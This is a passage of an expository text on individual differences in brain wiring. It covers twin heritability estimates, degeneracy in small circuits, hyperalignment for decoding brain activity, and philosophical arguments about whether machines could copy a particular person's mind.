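All the children had the same 12 networks in broadly the same places. The core of each network varied little from child to child, but its edges varied more. The largest differences were in association regions, which combine several kinds of information and support abilities such as language and planning. Regions that handle movement and vision differed least.

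Demeter and colleagues also marked the places where a child's connectivity differed from the average of 185 other children. They measured the overlap between two sets of marks as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, which gives 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical sets. The overlap was 0.74 between two halves of the same child's data and 0.29 between different children. The unusual places were therefore real features of each child, though even hours of scanning did not locate them perfectly.

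Individual layouts appear well before school age. Tu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Commonality and variability in functional networks in children under 5 years old*, mapped 49 children at ages two and three. On a scale where 1 means identical maps and 0 means unrelated ones, a child's two maps scored 0.52 on average and maps of different children scored 0.38. The score was higher within than between children for all 49. Each map was based on only about 19 minutes of usable data, so measurement error probably accounts for much of the mismatch between a child's own maps. Even at this age, the layouts varied most in association regions, particularly at the side of the frontal lobe and where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

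It is less clear whether people's brains become more different as they grow up. Demeter and colleagues found that brain connectivity correlated at about 0.54 on average between pairs of children, compared with 0.48 between pairs of adults. The difference remained when they used equal amounts of data from each person and when they compared the children with three adults scanned on the same machine. They propose a "starburst" model, in which brains start out similar and then diverge.

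Two of those adults had also been in the main adult group, so the team could compare scans of the same person on different machines. For one of them, the correlation was only about 0.54, no higher than between two different children, so changing machines can evidently hide much of a person's individuality.

Rai, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Network Topography in Pre-adolescent Children and Adults Using Naturalistic Precision fMRI*, did not find the same overall pattern. They mapped the brain networks of 24 children aged 6 to 8 and a parent of each, using an hour of usable data per person from scans taken while they watched videos. Among the 10 children and 22 adults who moved least, the children's network maps were about as similar to each other overall as the adults' were. Adults were more alike in three networks and children in one.

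Both results could be right. Rai and colleagues compared where networks lie, while Demeter and colleagues compared the strength of functional links, which can differ even when the layout is the same. Both samples were small, and neither team followed children into adulthood.

*Individualized mapping of functional brain networks in older adulthood* (Hughes, Krendl and colleagues, 2026) compared 112 people aged 18 to 35 with 176 aged 60 to 92. The older people's network layouts were more idiosyncratic, and individuals' layouts remained recognisable over two years. But the maps came from ordinary scans of 10 or 15 minutes, and movement can distort a map and make it look unusual. Where the team scanned both age groups in the same laboratory, they lost about 14% of the older people's data and 9% of the younger people's to movement.

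Rai and colleagues also tested whether a child's layout resembles a parent's. Across all 11 networks they examined, related pairs were not significantly more alike than unrelated ones. Four individual networks did show a family resemblance, but of only 0.01 to 0.02 on the overlap scale. A parent and child usually share a home as well as genes, so even a strong resemblance could be due to either.

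### Estimating heritability from twins

Comparing twins can help separate the effects of genes and environment. Identical twins have nearly the same genome, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If genetic differences matter for a trait, identical twins should be more alike in that trait than fraternal twins.

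Chen, Moraczewski and Taylor (2025), in *Improving accuracy and precision of heritability estimation in twin studies*, set out the standard calculation. It divides the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1:

- h², heritability, the share due to genetic differences
- c², shared environment, the share due to surroundings that make twins alike
- e², unique environment, the share due to everything that makes identical twins differ

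The correlation between twins equals the share of the variation that comes from what they have in common. Identical twins have all of the genetic share in common and fraternal twins half of it, so

rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

where rMZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves half of h², and the other two shares follow:

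h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = rMZ − h² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Suppose the strength of a brain connection correlates at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.4. Shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.3) − 0.5, or 0.1, of the variation, and unique environment accounts for the remaining 0.5.

That last 0.5 includes developmental noise and measurement error as well as any effect of experience. Measurement error contributes because imprecise measurement makes any two people's scores less alike. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should separate out the error.

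To do so, they need to know the measurement's reliability, the share of the measured variation that reflects real differences between people. If the reliability is 0.7, the other 0.3 is error, which lowers both twin correlations by the same factor. Dividing by 0.7 corrects them, giving 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, for identical twins and 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, for fraternal twins. The formulas now give a heritability of about 0.57, a shared environment of 0.14 and a unique environment of 0.29. Measurement error made up more than half of the original estimate for unique environment.

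Reliability depends on how much a person's results fluctuate and how many of them researchers average. Chen and colleagues express it as

U = 1/(1 + R²/T)

where T is the number of trials and R compares the typical scatter of one person's trials with the typical spread between people. If the scatter is three times the spread, averaging 20 trials gives a reliability of 0.69. If it is ten times the spread, even 100 trials give only 0.5, and an uncorrected heritability would be half the true value.

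They tried this on the reaction times of 1,102 twins, aged nine to eleven, in a selective attention test with an easy and a hard condition. After correction, heritability was about 0.4 in both conditions. Psychologists usually care more about how much the hard condition slows a person down. That difference varied so much from trial to trial that its heritability could have been almost anything, even after correction, which can remove the average effect of noise but not the uncertainty it adds.

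### How heritable are links between brain regions?

The highest heritability estimates come from structural links, the large bundles of axons that diffusion MRI traces. *Genetic influences on hub connectivity of the human connectome* (Arnatkeviciute, Fulcher and colleagues, 2021) estimated the heritability of 12,924 links between 360 brain regions, using data from 234 identical twins, 120 fraternal twins and some of their siblings. Heritability averaged 0.45 but ranged from 0 to 0.99 across links. Shared environment accounted for less than 8% of the variation on average.

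Heritability was highest for links between hubs, the regions that connect to unusually many others. The researchers found that random growth models could produce networks with hubs, but the hubs tended to be in the wrong places, and that adding information about gene activity could improve the models. Genetic differences may therefore matter most for the long, resource-intensive links that connect distant parts of the brain. However, the team's main measure of a link's strength reflects myelin and crossing fibres as well as the number of axons.

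Heritability estimates are lower for functional links. *The heritability of multi-modal connectivity in human brain activity* (Colclough, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports an average heritability of 17% for links among 39 brain regions, based on scans of 820 people, including 103 identical and 54 fraternal twin pairs. Shared environment contributed about 2%. No single link's heritability was statistically significant after correction for the number of links tested, so the average is much more trustworthy than the figure for any one link.

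The same team examined a smaller group, 32 pairs of twins, with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and so avoids the problem of blood vessels. For rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles a second, the average heritability was 19%, although with so few twins the true figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 26%. This finding makes it less likely that the functional MRI result comes only from inherited differences in blood vessels.

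Ribeiro and colleagues' estimates of average heritability for separate functional networks ranged from 0.20 to 0.37. One of the visual networks had the highest heritability, yet the visual networks were among the least useful for identifying individuals. Both findings can hold because heritability measures how much of the variation between people is genetic, not how large that variation is, so even slight differences in a network could be largely genetic.

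These figures do not show that genes influence structure more than function. Functional links change with alertness and activity, and the formulas count these fluctuations as unique environment. If a functional link had a reliability of 0.5, a measured heritability of 0.17 would correspond to 0.34 after correcting for that unreliability. All three studies also drew on the same pool of Human Connectome Project volunteers, so their agreement that shared environment matters little is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate groups would be.

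### Brain responses to films

Most of these functional scans recorded people at rest, when each person may be thinking about something different. *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* (Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues, August 2026) compared people while they all watched the same film clips. The 178 viewers included 51 pairs of identical twins and 34 pairs of fraternal twins. On a second day they watched largely different clips, which let the team check each result.

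The researchers correlated the rise and fall of activity between pairs of viewers in each of 400 patches of cortex. On this measure, identical twins were 59% more alike than unrelated people of the same age and sex, and fraternal twins were 29% more alike.

The twin formulas require a single number for each person rather than a full record of activity, so the team used a method that relates the similarity of every pair of people to their genetic relatedness. Using the whole record also gave more precise results. With 51 identical and 34 fraternal pairs, the formulas would give the hypothetical heritability of 0.4 a margin of error of about ±0.7, which is too wide to be useful.

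The method as the team describes it has no separate term for shared environment, so its estimate of genetic effects could include the effects of a common upbringing. But fraternal twins' extra similarity is 29%, almost exactly half of identical twins' 59%, as one would expect if genes alone were responsible. A large effect of shared environment would have brought the two figures closer.

The heritability of activity averaged only about 0.07, though it reached 0.25 in some patches. Functional connectivity during the films was much more heritable, at about 0.36. Gruskin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to noise. Each point in the activity record is one reading from one patch at one second, whereas a functional link summarises many minutes of activity in two patches.

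The team also separated slow changes in activity from fast ones. The slowest changes, which take 50 seconds to about four minutes to rise and fall, were over 50% more heritable than the activity as a whole, and the increase was greatest in association regions. Slow activity in these regions often follows a story or a social situation, while fast activity in sensory regions follows sights and sounds. Genetic differences may therefore affect how people follow a plot more than how they perceive a flash of light. The researchers warn that they inferred this from where and how fast the activity occurred, since they did not vary the plot or the lights.

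### Where the brain processes a film and how

Two viewers can differ in where they process something or in how they process it. Suppose one point on Marta's cortex responds to faces and a neighbouring point responds to speech, while in Rui's brain the two are swapped. A point-by-point comparison would make their brains look very different, even if both brains respond to faces and speech in the same way.

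Gruskin and colleagues used a technique called hyperalignment to remove such differences in location. For each viewer, software found combinations of readings from neighbouring points that matched a pattern common to the whole group. In the invented case, it would swap Rui's two points. The team learned the combinations from one day's scans and applied them to the other day's, so they could not tailor the match to the responses they were testing. Any remaining similarity between twins should mainly reflect how their brains process a film.

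The heritability of activity fell by 31–33% when the software learned from responses to films, and by 25–30% when it learned from functional connectivity at rest. So roughly a third of the genetic influence on activity concerned where the brain does its processing. The true share could be larger, because the software could combine points only within patches of about ten square centimetres and would have missed larger shifts in location. Heritability did fall further when the patches were larger.

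The neural timescale, one feature of how brains process a film, is how long activity at a point keeps resembling its own recent past. People with longer timescales seem to combine information over longer periods. When the team adjusted for differences in timescale, the heritability of activity dropped by 20–30% in some areas that process speech, but it changed significantly in only 5.5% of points. The average timescale across each person's whole cortex had a heritability of 0.38 on one day and 0.75 on the other. Since people's genes were the same on both days, the difference shows how imprecise such estimates are with so few twins.

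Genetic differences accounted for less than half of the variation in both activity and connectivity. Gruskin and colleagues suggest that life experience, people's state at the time, and interactions between genes and environment contribute to the rest. Measurement error and developmental noise must also contribute, and this experiment could not separate them.

### The limits of twin estimates

The twin formulas assume that shared environment makes identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. But parents may treat identical twins more similarly, and the twins may spend more time together. If this raised the identical twins' correlation in the example from 0.45 to 0.5, the true heritability would be 2 × (0.45 − 0.3), or 0.3, and the formula's estimate of 0.4 would be too high.

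It is harder to decide how to count similar treatment when the twins' own genes bring it about, as when teachers give two early readers more advanced books. The effect of the books then counts towards heritability, even though it reached the twins' brains through experience.

Heritability also depends on the population. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation to a trait and everything else contributes 6, which makes the heritability 0.4. If better schools for the poorest children reduced the other sources to 2 units, heritability would rise to 4/6, or 0.67, though nobody's genes changed. Flies in an isogenic strain have practically no genetic differences, so heritability among them is zero, yet genes still guide the growth of every fly's brain. The people in Gruskin and colleagues' study were healthy, between 22 and 36 years old, and almost 90% white, and the estimates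 could differ for other groups.

Heritability describes differences within a group. If the strength of a brain link has a heritability of 0.4, genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that group. This doesn't mean that genes made 40% of the link in any one person and the environment made the rest, because the link could not have formed without both. Twin studies also estimate the total effect of genetic differences without identifying the variants responsible, so even a high heritability doesn't mean that a laboratory could work out the link from a person's DNA. Even an identical twin's scan would be a poor substitute for a person's own, so mapping someone's networks would require scanning that person.

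## Which wiring differences matter for cognition

Some differences in wiring between two people's brains may have no effect on how they think. Others may make one person calmer or quicker at arithmetic than the other, and some may be one person's memory of a particular event.

### Different circuits, same rhythm

Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, distinguished it from redundancy, in which identical parts back each other up. A spare tyre is redundant. A bus and a bicycle are degenerate ways for Marta to get to work, since either will do on most days, but only the bicycle helps during a bus strike. One of Edelman and Gally's examples is the genetic code, in which several different three-letter stretches of DNA specify the same building block of a protein.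 (Philosophers make a related claim about minds, called multiple realizability.)

Neuroscientists have studied degeneracy closely in a small circuit that moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Three groups of neurons fire in a fixed, repeating order called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the circuit's properties must be set to produce this rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They had five versions of one neuron, five of another and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations of neurons. Four of the synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could each take six, which gives 135,000 combinations of strengths. They simulated every combination of neurons with every combination of strengths, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

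About 4 million of the circuits (20%) fired in the right order. The researchers then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst of firing. On all 15, 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) fell within the animals' range. They included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, but the seventh was nearly always weak.

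There are many ways to build a working circuit, but a circuit with randomly chosen properties would usually fail. A synaptic strength that suits one set of neurons can ruin the rhythm in another. The 2.2% figure depends on which synaptic strengths the team tested.

A model can only show that such variety is possible. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question the conclusion that real circuits are built from such disparate parts. Measured circuits do vary considerably, though less than the models allow. Many of the properties that matter for the real circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals, according to *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018). In the simulations, the strongest synapses were more than 30 times as strong as the weakest nonzero ones.

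Synapses may not be the most sensitive part of this circuit. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models that produced similar rhythms in different ways. They randomly altered either the synapses or the neurons' ion channels, by up to 100%, and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, it survived changes to the synapses better. A perfect map of this circuit's synapses would therefore leave out the properties the rhythm depends on most. They point out that nobody has run the same test on a model of the cortex, where the result could differ because many synapses are excitatory, while all those in the stomach model are inhibitory.

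### Alike until something goes wrong

Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can fail differently under stress. In crabs, the neurons of one rhythmic circuit keep almost the same relative timing between 7 and 23°C. *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012) reports that above 23°C the timing varied more from animal to animal. Some of this variation came from experience, since circuits from crabs that had spent at least three weeks in cold water were less regular in the heat than those from crabs kept in warm water.

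Acidity has a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, tested circuits from 15 crabs. The rhythm generally persisted from pH 6.1 to 8.8. Beyond that range, some circuits fell silent while others kept going, probably because the crabs' neurons had different mixtures of ion channels, although the team did not measure these.

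Two stresses can also interact. In the models in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, a circuit could withstand a simulated drug at one temperature but fail at another.

These results make it harder to call any difference harmless. Suppose Marta and Rui catch the same dangerous prescriptions on ordinary days, but after a night without sleep she becomes careless and he becomes slow. A machine that matched them both on ordinary days could check prescriptions, but it could still be an inaccurate copy of Marta's behaviour. The error would only show up if someone tested the machine under conditions where she and Rui behave differently.

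### A memory centre with a third more cells

A brain can also adjust to an unusual number of neurons. In the fly's memory centre, neurons called Kenyon cells receive signals about smells, and flies learn by changing the synapses from these cells to output neurons. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports about 2,590 Kenyon cells on each side of one fly's brain and 1,917 on the only side mapped in another, a difference of 35% (rounded down to 30% in the paper). Most of the difference comes from one type of Kenyon cell, which is almost twice as numerous in the first fly. Larvae that get too little protein can grow extra cells of this type, so diet may have contributed.

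As a group, these cells had nearly the same share of connections in both circuits. They received about 45% of all synapses onto Kenyon cells and about 55% of the input to Kenyon cells from projection neurons, which carry information about smells. Their share of the inhibition from a single giant neuron that damps the whole memory centre was also constant, as was their contribution to the output neurons. Each cell in the larger group therefore received less excitation and less inhibition, but the ratio between the two stayed about the same.

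The flies differed in how many types of projection neuron sent input to each Kenyon cell, with about 5.8 in the fly with more Kenyon cells and 8.8 in the other. This looks like a useful adjustment. Kenyon cells help a fly tell smells apart by responding to particular combinations of inputs, and in the researchers' model, the number of inputs per cell that kept smells most distinct was lower when there were more cells.

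But nobody tested whether the two flies learned equally well, and two animals are too few to establish a rule. Earlier experiments suggest the opposite, since each Kenyon cell seemed to get slightly more inputs when researchers genetically added more of these cells.

In flies, projection neurons connect to Kenyon cells largely at random, so the same smell activates a different scattered set of Kenyon cells in each fly. Two flies can still both learn that the smell predicts a shock, because each changes the synapses of whichever cells respond. But copying the changed synapses from one fly into the other might make the second fly avoid the wrong smell, or no smell at all.

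### Reading one brain with data from others

Researchers who try to work out what a person is seeing or doing from brain activity, which they call decoding, face the same problem. A program trained on Rui's scans has learned what his patterns mean, and Marta's are different. Hyperalignment, which Gruskin and colleagues used to remove differences in location, can translate between them. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, describe the method as a search for the tables Rᵢ that minimise

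Σ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖

Bᵢ holds person i's responses, with a row for each moment of a film and a column for each point on the cortex. Rᵢ rotates that person's patterns into a common space, M is the average of everyone's rotated patterns, and the double bars denote the size of the mismatch. In practice, a computer rotates each person's data towards the average of the others and updates the average as it goes.

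A rotation turns all of a person's patterns together, so it doesn't change how similar they are to one another. Suppose two points on Rui's cortex respond to a dog with (5, 0) and to a car with (0, 5). In Marta's brain the responses are (3, 4) and (−4, 3), where a negative number means less activity than usual. In both brains, the responses to the dog and the car are 7.1 units apart. A single rotation, which turns any pair (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), converts both of Rui's responses into Marta's. The same rotation can predict her response to something new. If Rui responds to a cat with (4, 1), Marta should respond with (1.6, 3.8), which is close to her response to a dog.

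Real brains follow this scheme only approximately, but it helps a great deal. Haxby and colleagues describe a test in which software used other people's brain responses to identify which short segment of a film a person was watching. Guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Lining up the brains by anatomy gave 1.0% accuracy, and hyperalignment gave 13.7%. For finger movements, where there are far fewer possibilities, *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* reports 94.7% accuracy for programs trained on a person's own scans. Programs trained on other people's scans reached 88.8% with hyperalignment and 46.0% with anatomical alignment. Using other people's data therefore lowered accuracy by about six percentage points with hyperalignment and 49 without it.

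Hyperalignment still needs scans of the new person, because the software has to find that person's rotation. Without those scans, accuracy falls much further. In *ZEBRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a program on seven people and used it to reconstruct the pictures that an eighth was looking at. One measure of accuracy is how often the reconstruction resembles the real picture more than an unrelated one, so guessing gives 50%. Their program scored 71.5%. An earlier program, MindTuner, scored 83.5% with one hour of scans from the person and 93.8% with 40 hours, though some of the gap may come from differences between the programs. Training on more people helped, with the ZEBRA score for one participant rising from 63.7% to 72.3% as the training group grew from four people to seven. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) still describes decoding without any data from the new person as largely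 unsolved.

The newest results come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. In *CHORUS*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program on recordings from nine people, then used it to identify which of 200 pictures a tenth person had seen. It was right 28% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The researchers then gave it all 200 of the new person's responses without indicating which picture went with which response. Aligning these responses with the ones the program predicted for an average person raised its accuracy to 78%.

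A new person differed from that average mostly by a shift and a rotation, much as hyperalignment assumes. The 78% is somewhat inflated, because during calibration the program could assume that each picture had appeared exactly once. It reached 63% when the responses arrived one at a time. In a separate group of 20 people with cheaper equipment, the full method reached only 20%.

Much of the difference between people's brain responses to pictures therefore seems to lie in how those responses are arranged. This is encouraging for attempts to model how people in general see. But these experiments show everyone the same things in order to find what people share. Other people's scans could help a program recognise that Marta is looking at a dog, but they could not supply her memory of a particular dog.

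### Predicting test scores from scans

Another way to look for wiring that matters is to test whether people with different brain scans also get different scores on cognitive tests. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined this in three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. The typical correlation between one brain measure and one psychological measure was about 0.01. The strongest 1% of correlations were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a separate sample was 0.16. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even 0.16 accounts for only 2.6% of the variation in scores.

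Such weak links are hard to measure accurately. With 25 people, a common sample size at the time, chance alone could shift a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction. The strong links reported in small studies were often due to chance. Marek and colleagues found that results became reasonably repeatable only with thousands of people.

Combining many links works better. Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018), in *A distributed brain network predicts general intelligence from resting-state human neuroimaging data*, used an hour of scanning from each of 884 people to predict about 20% of the variation in general intelligence (a correlation of about 0.45). On an IQ scale, 95% of people score within about 29 points of the average. If a scan accounts for 20% of the variation, 95% of people will score within about 26 points of their prediction, so the scan helps in comparing large groups,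 but we learn little from it about an individual such as Marta.

Longer scans also improve predictions. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, analysed 76 measures of people's abilities and other characteristics in nine datasets. For scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy depended on the total scanning time across all participants, so scanning 1,000 people for 20 minutes each was about as useful as scanning 2,000 people for ten. Beyond 20 minutes, adding people helped more than adding minutes. But because recruiting people is expensive, 30-minute scans were the most economical on average, costing 22% less than ten-minute scans. Earlier predictions were therefore weak partly because the scans were short and noisy.

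Wiring could be important for thinking even if scans of it predict test scores only weakly. Scans miss individual synapses, and degeneracy could hide even a strong effect. In Prinz and colleagues' working circuits, most synapses could have any strength, so the strength of one synapse would be a poor predictor of whether a circuit worked. Yet changing that synapse in a particular circuit might stop the rhythm. If Marta and Rui reach the same test score with different wiring, no single pattern of links will go with high scores in everyone. A link that is equally strong in every brain cannot correlate with test scores, even if it is necessary for thinking.

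A program can predict people's test scores from their brain scans even if the brain connections it uses don't cause those scores. Schooling or poor health, for example, might affect both the scan and the score.

### Neutral, trait and memory differences

To find out what a particular difference does, researchers generally have to change it and see what happens.

A neutral difference has no effect on what the brain does. Differences in how motor axons branch in the mouse ear muscle may be neutral, because Lu and colleagues saw no appreciable difference in how the muscles worked. Better evidence would come from altering the wiring in a living animal and finding that its behaviour stayed the same across many tasks. The animal would also have to be tested under heat, hunger and other stresses, since a difference between two crabs that is neutral at 15°C may matter at 25°C. Failing to find a correlation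 in brain scans is much weaker evidence, for the reasons above.

A trait difference is a wiring difference that shifts a lasting tendency, such as how straight a fly walks. It should predict the behaviour of untested individuals, and changing it should change the behaviour. The uneven wiring of the fly's dorsal cluster neurons nearly meets both conditions. The link Churgin and colleagues found between brain activity and a fly's odour preference meets only the first. Most of the evidence from human scans is also only correlational, and much of it predicts less well.

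A memory difference stores something an individual has learned. It should appear during learning, and removing it should erase that memory but no others. Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015) ran such a test in mice, described in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*. As the mice learned to balance on a rotating rod, the team tagged dendritic spines that had just grown or swollen, using a protein that makes spines shrink under light. Shrinking these spines disrupted the new skill, but shrinking spines tagged during a different task in the same region of the cortex did not. Nobody can do this to a person, and a memory of a conversation probably involves many more brain regions than a balancing skill.

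One synapse can belong to more than one of these groups. If her brother's unpaid loan left Marta warier of lending to anyone, the same synaptic changes might hold part of the memory and part of the wariness. A synapse's size doesn't show which group it belongs to, either. Weak connections vary most between flies, and some of that variation may be harmless noise, but learning can also weaken a synapse. In an electron microscope image, a synapse that is small by accident may look the same as one that is small because of something Marta learned. Unless researchers find a way to tell them apart, anyone trying to copy her mind would have to preserve both.

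## Arguments that individuality limits what machines can reproduce

A copy of Marta's mind would have to preserve a huge amount of detail about her brain. Some writers argue that no machine could do this, even with excellent measurements. Others argue that a machine without a history of growth or selection could not think as people do at all.

### One concert, two brains

The psychologist Robert Epstein, in *The empty brain* (2016), an essay for the magazine Aeon, described what he called the "uniqueness problem". He imagines two people listening to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony at the same concert. His argument runs roughly as follows:

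1. An experience changes a brain by altering the structure that is already there.
2. Each person's brain has a different structure, built up over a different life, so the same experience changes each brain differently.
3. The state of a brain therefore means nothing outside the body that produced it, and perhaps nothing without its owner's whole life history.
4. So a computer that simulated all 86 billion neurons from a snapshot would not reproduce the person's mind.

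The first two premises are reasonable, but Epstein goes too far when he calls the changes in two listeners' brains "almost certainly" completely different. Hyperalignment works only because people's responses to a film have much in common, although the lasting changes it leaves may be less alike.

The third premise does not follow from the first two. In the earlier example of learning, anyone who knew the current synapse strength, firing rates and threshold could calculate the next round without knowing the previous ones. Likewise, Marta's past can affect what she does next only through what it has left in her brain, body or surroundings.

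Epstein takes the point about life history from the neurobiologist Steven Rose, and it applies to interpreting a brain. A researcher who found an enlarged synapse in Marta's brain could not tell that it came from her brother's unpaid loan. But people can copy things they cannot interpret, for example by photocopying a page in an undeciphered script. Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison. Two networks that start with different random connection strengths and learn from the same pictures end up with different strengths, and nobody can say what most of the individual strengths mean. Epstein's first two premises are true of these networks, yet anyone can copy either network exactly.

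To copy a brain, researchers would have to know which of its features to record and how those features change over time. *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people probably could not copy a brain without first working out how it functions. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it comes from ignorance about brains in general, so it would remain even if everyone's wiring were identical.

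Epstein's point about the body is stronger. Marta's brain constantly receives signals from her heart, gut and muscles, and hormones affect how she reacts. A simulation of her neurons alone would lack these inputs and might quickly stop behaving like her. Its builders would have to simulate her body too, or at least the signals it sends.

He also argues that a brain, unlike a computer, has no on-off switch, so the person is gone if it stops functioning. But surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient to around 20°C and stop the circulation for about half an hour. The brain's electrical activity stops, and patients generally wake with their memories. Long-term memories evidently do not depend on neurons firing without interruption, although the cells have to survive.

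Epstein's uniqueness problem rests on his broader claim that brains do not process information or store memories. He asked a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, and the result was much worse than the drawing she made while looking at one. He concludes that her brain held no image of the bill. Her drawing shows that she remembered little detail, but Epstein accepts that seeing dollar bills had changed her brain in a way that let her draw one at all. Many neuroscientists would call that change a stored memory. The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* takes the opposite view, that neural systems combine signals and turn inputs into outputs, more or less as computers do.

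In *Brains beyond computers*, Romain Brette (2026) objects that a machine is something a person made for a purpose, using knowledge and planning, and that living things need not be machines. But a storm is not a machine in that sense either, and meteorologists simulate storms on computers. A simulation can still leave out something important, since a simulated storm produces no actual rain. For human-level ability, though, the omission may not matter, because a simulated pharmacist's warning about two drugs is as useful as Marta's.

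### Growth and shortcuts

In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), Hiesinger focuses on how a brain develops before a person has any experiences to remember. He argues that the wiring information missing from the genome can arise only through growth, which takes time and energy. If human intelligence depends on that information, a machine will need to grow too, under rules that evolution has selected. Unlike Epstein's argument, this one implies a limit even on human-level ability in machines.

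He illustrates it in a 2022 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, with a pattern called rule 110. It consists of rows of black and white squares, each row determined by the one above. A square is black if the square directly above it, or the one above and to the right, is black, unless all three of the nearest squares above are black. Starting from one black square, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first six rows are:

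1
11
111
1101
11111
110001

Rule 110 can be stated in one sentence, but mathematicians have proved that its patterns can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable first row. Therefore, no general method can answer every question about what a pattern will eventually do. Hiesinger concludes that the only way to find row 1,000 is to work through the rows before it. He says rule 110 is much too simple to be a good model of brain development, and uses it only to show how much a short description can produce.

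His argument is most convincing about predicting a brain from its genome. Nobody knows of a formula that would turn Marta's DNA into a wiring diagram, though a proof about rule 110 doesn't establish anything about brains. Even a perfect simulation of growth from her genome would not reproduce her wiring, because brain growth involves chance, whereas rule 110 gives the same pattern every time. The simulated brain would resemble hers only as closely as an identical twin's would.

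Measuring a finished brain does not require simulating its development, just as someone who has row 1,000 on paper can copy it without knowing the rule or any earlier row. The researchers who mapped the fly's connectome did not have to simulate the fly's development first. If measuring Marta's brain turns out to be impossible, the reason will be the limits of microscopes and scanners, not the length of the process that built it.

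A third route, training, aims to match what a brain can do without matching its wiring. Hiesinger and his colleagues tried growing artificial networks from simulated genomes instead. They altered a genome at random, grew a network from it, tested the network and kept the genome if the network did well. Even a very simple version took orders of magnitude more computing power than ordinary training and, at the time of the interview, had never produced better results. Hiesinger concedes that he sees no reason to grow a network for a single task such as recognising faces.

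His doubts concern general intelligence. Networks that learn a new task often forget an old one, and he points out that nobody had yet trained a network to do everything a monarch butterfly does, even though the insect weighs only about half a gram. Since then, single networks have learned many tasks, from translation to programming, without any simulated growth. That weakens the case that a wide range of abilities requires growth, but it does not show that training can produce every human ability.

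Shuvaev and colleagues' digit-reading networks suggest that training can produce the same ability as rules for growth. Compact rules gave the rebuilt network a head start, but the original network had acquired that ability through ordinary training.

Hiesinger also asks whether a trained network could ever be what human brains are. This question is closer to the goal of replicating typical human cognition, and growth may matter more to it. He notes that teenagers clearly behave differently from toddlers, and some of the difference arises because the brain is still developing. A model of how people think at every age would have to reproduce such differences, either by simulating growth or by learning from people of different ages.

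### Selection among variable circuits

Gerald Edelman, who wrote about degeneracy with Joseph Gally, had earlier shared a Nobel Prize for his work on antibodies. The immune system produces an enormous variety of antibodies before it meets a particular germ. Cells whose antibodies happen to fit the germ then multiply, so the process selects among existing antibody shapes rather than creating new ones to match the germ.

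In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Edelman proposed that brains work in a similar way. Development produces many groups of neurons with slightly different wiring. As an animal explores the world, some groups happen to respond usefully, and the synapses within and between them strengthen. Groups in different areas also exchange signals, which keeps their activity coordinated. Suppose Marta's brain happens to develop 1,000 groups that each respond to a slightly different mixture of shapes, and 20 of them respond to her brother's face. Seeing him repeatedly strengthens those 20. Rui could learn to recognise the same man with a different set of groups.

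Edelman concluded that the brain is not a computer. In his view, a computer follows instructions and handles symbols whose meanings someone has fixed in advance, while a brain has to divide an unlabelled world into categories for itself, using circuits that differ from person to person. If human thought depends on this kind of selection, a machine that only follows fixed instructions can't match human ability or think in a typically human way.

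This objection applies to one way of programming machines. A programmer can also write instructions for producing variation and selecting from it, without knowing what solution will emerge, as Hiesinger's artificial genomes illustrate. Edelman himself did not think selection required living tissue. His group built a series of robots, named Darwin, whose simulated circuits learned to categorize objects.

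The evidence that brains rely on selection is mixed. The loss of surplus synapses and the competition between axons for muscle fibres both look like selection. But surface proteins, such as those Lyu and colleagues altered, direct axons to particular partners, which is closer to instruction.

In his 1989 critique *Neural Edelmanism*, Francis Crick found no worthwhile analogy between selection among groups of neurons and natural selection. In evolution, successful organisms leave offspring that resemble them but vary, so improvements can build up over generations. A successful group of neurons becomes stronger but does not reproduce. The brain may still select among circuits without being Darwinian in this fuller sense.

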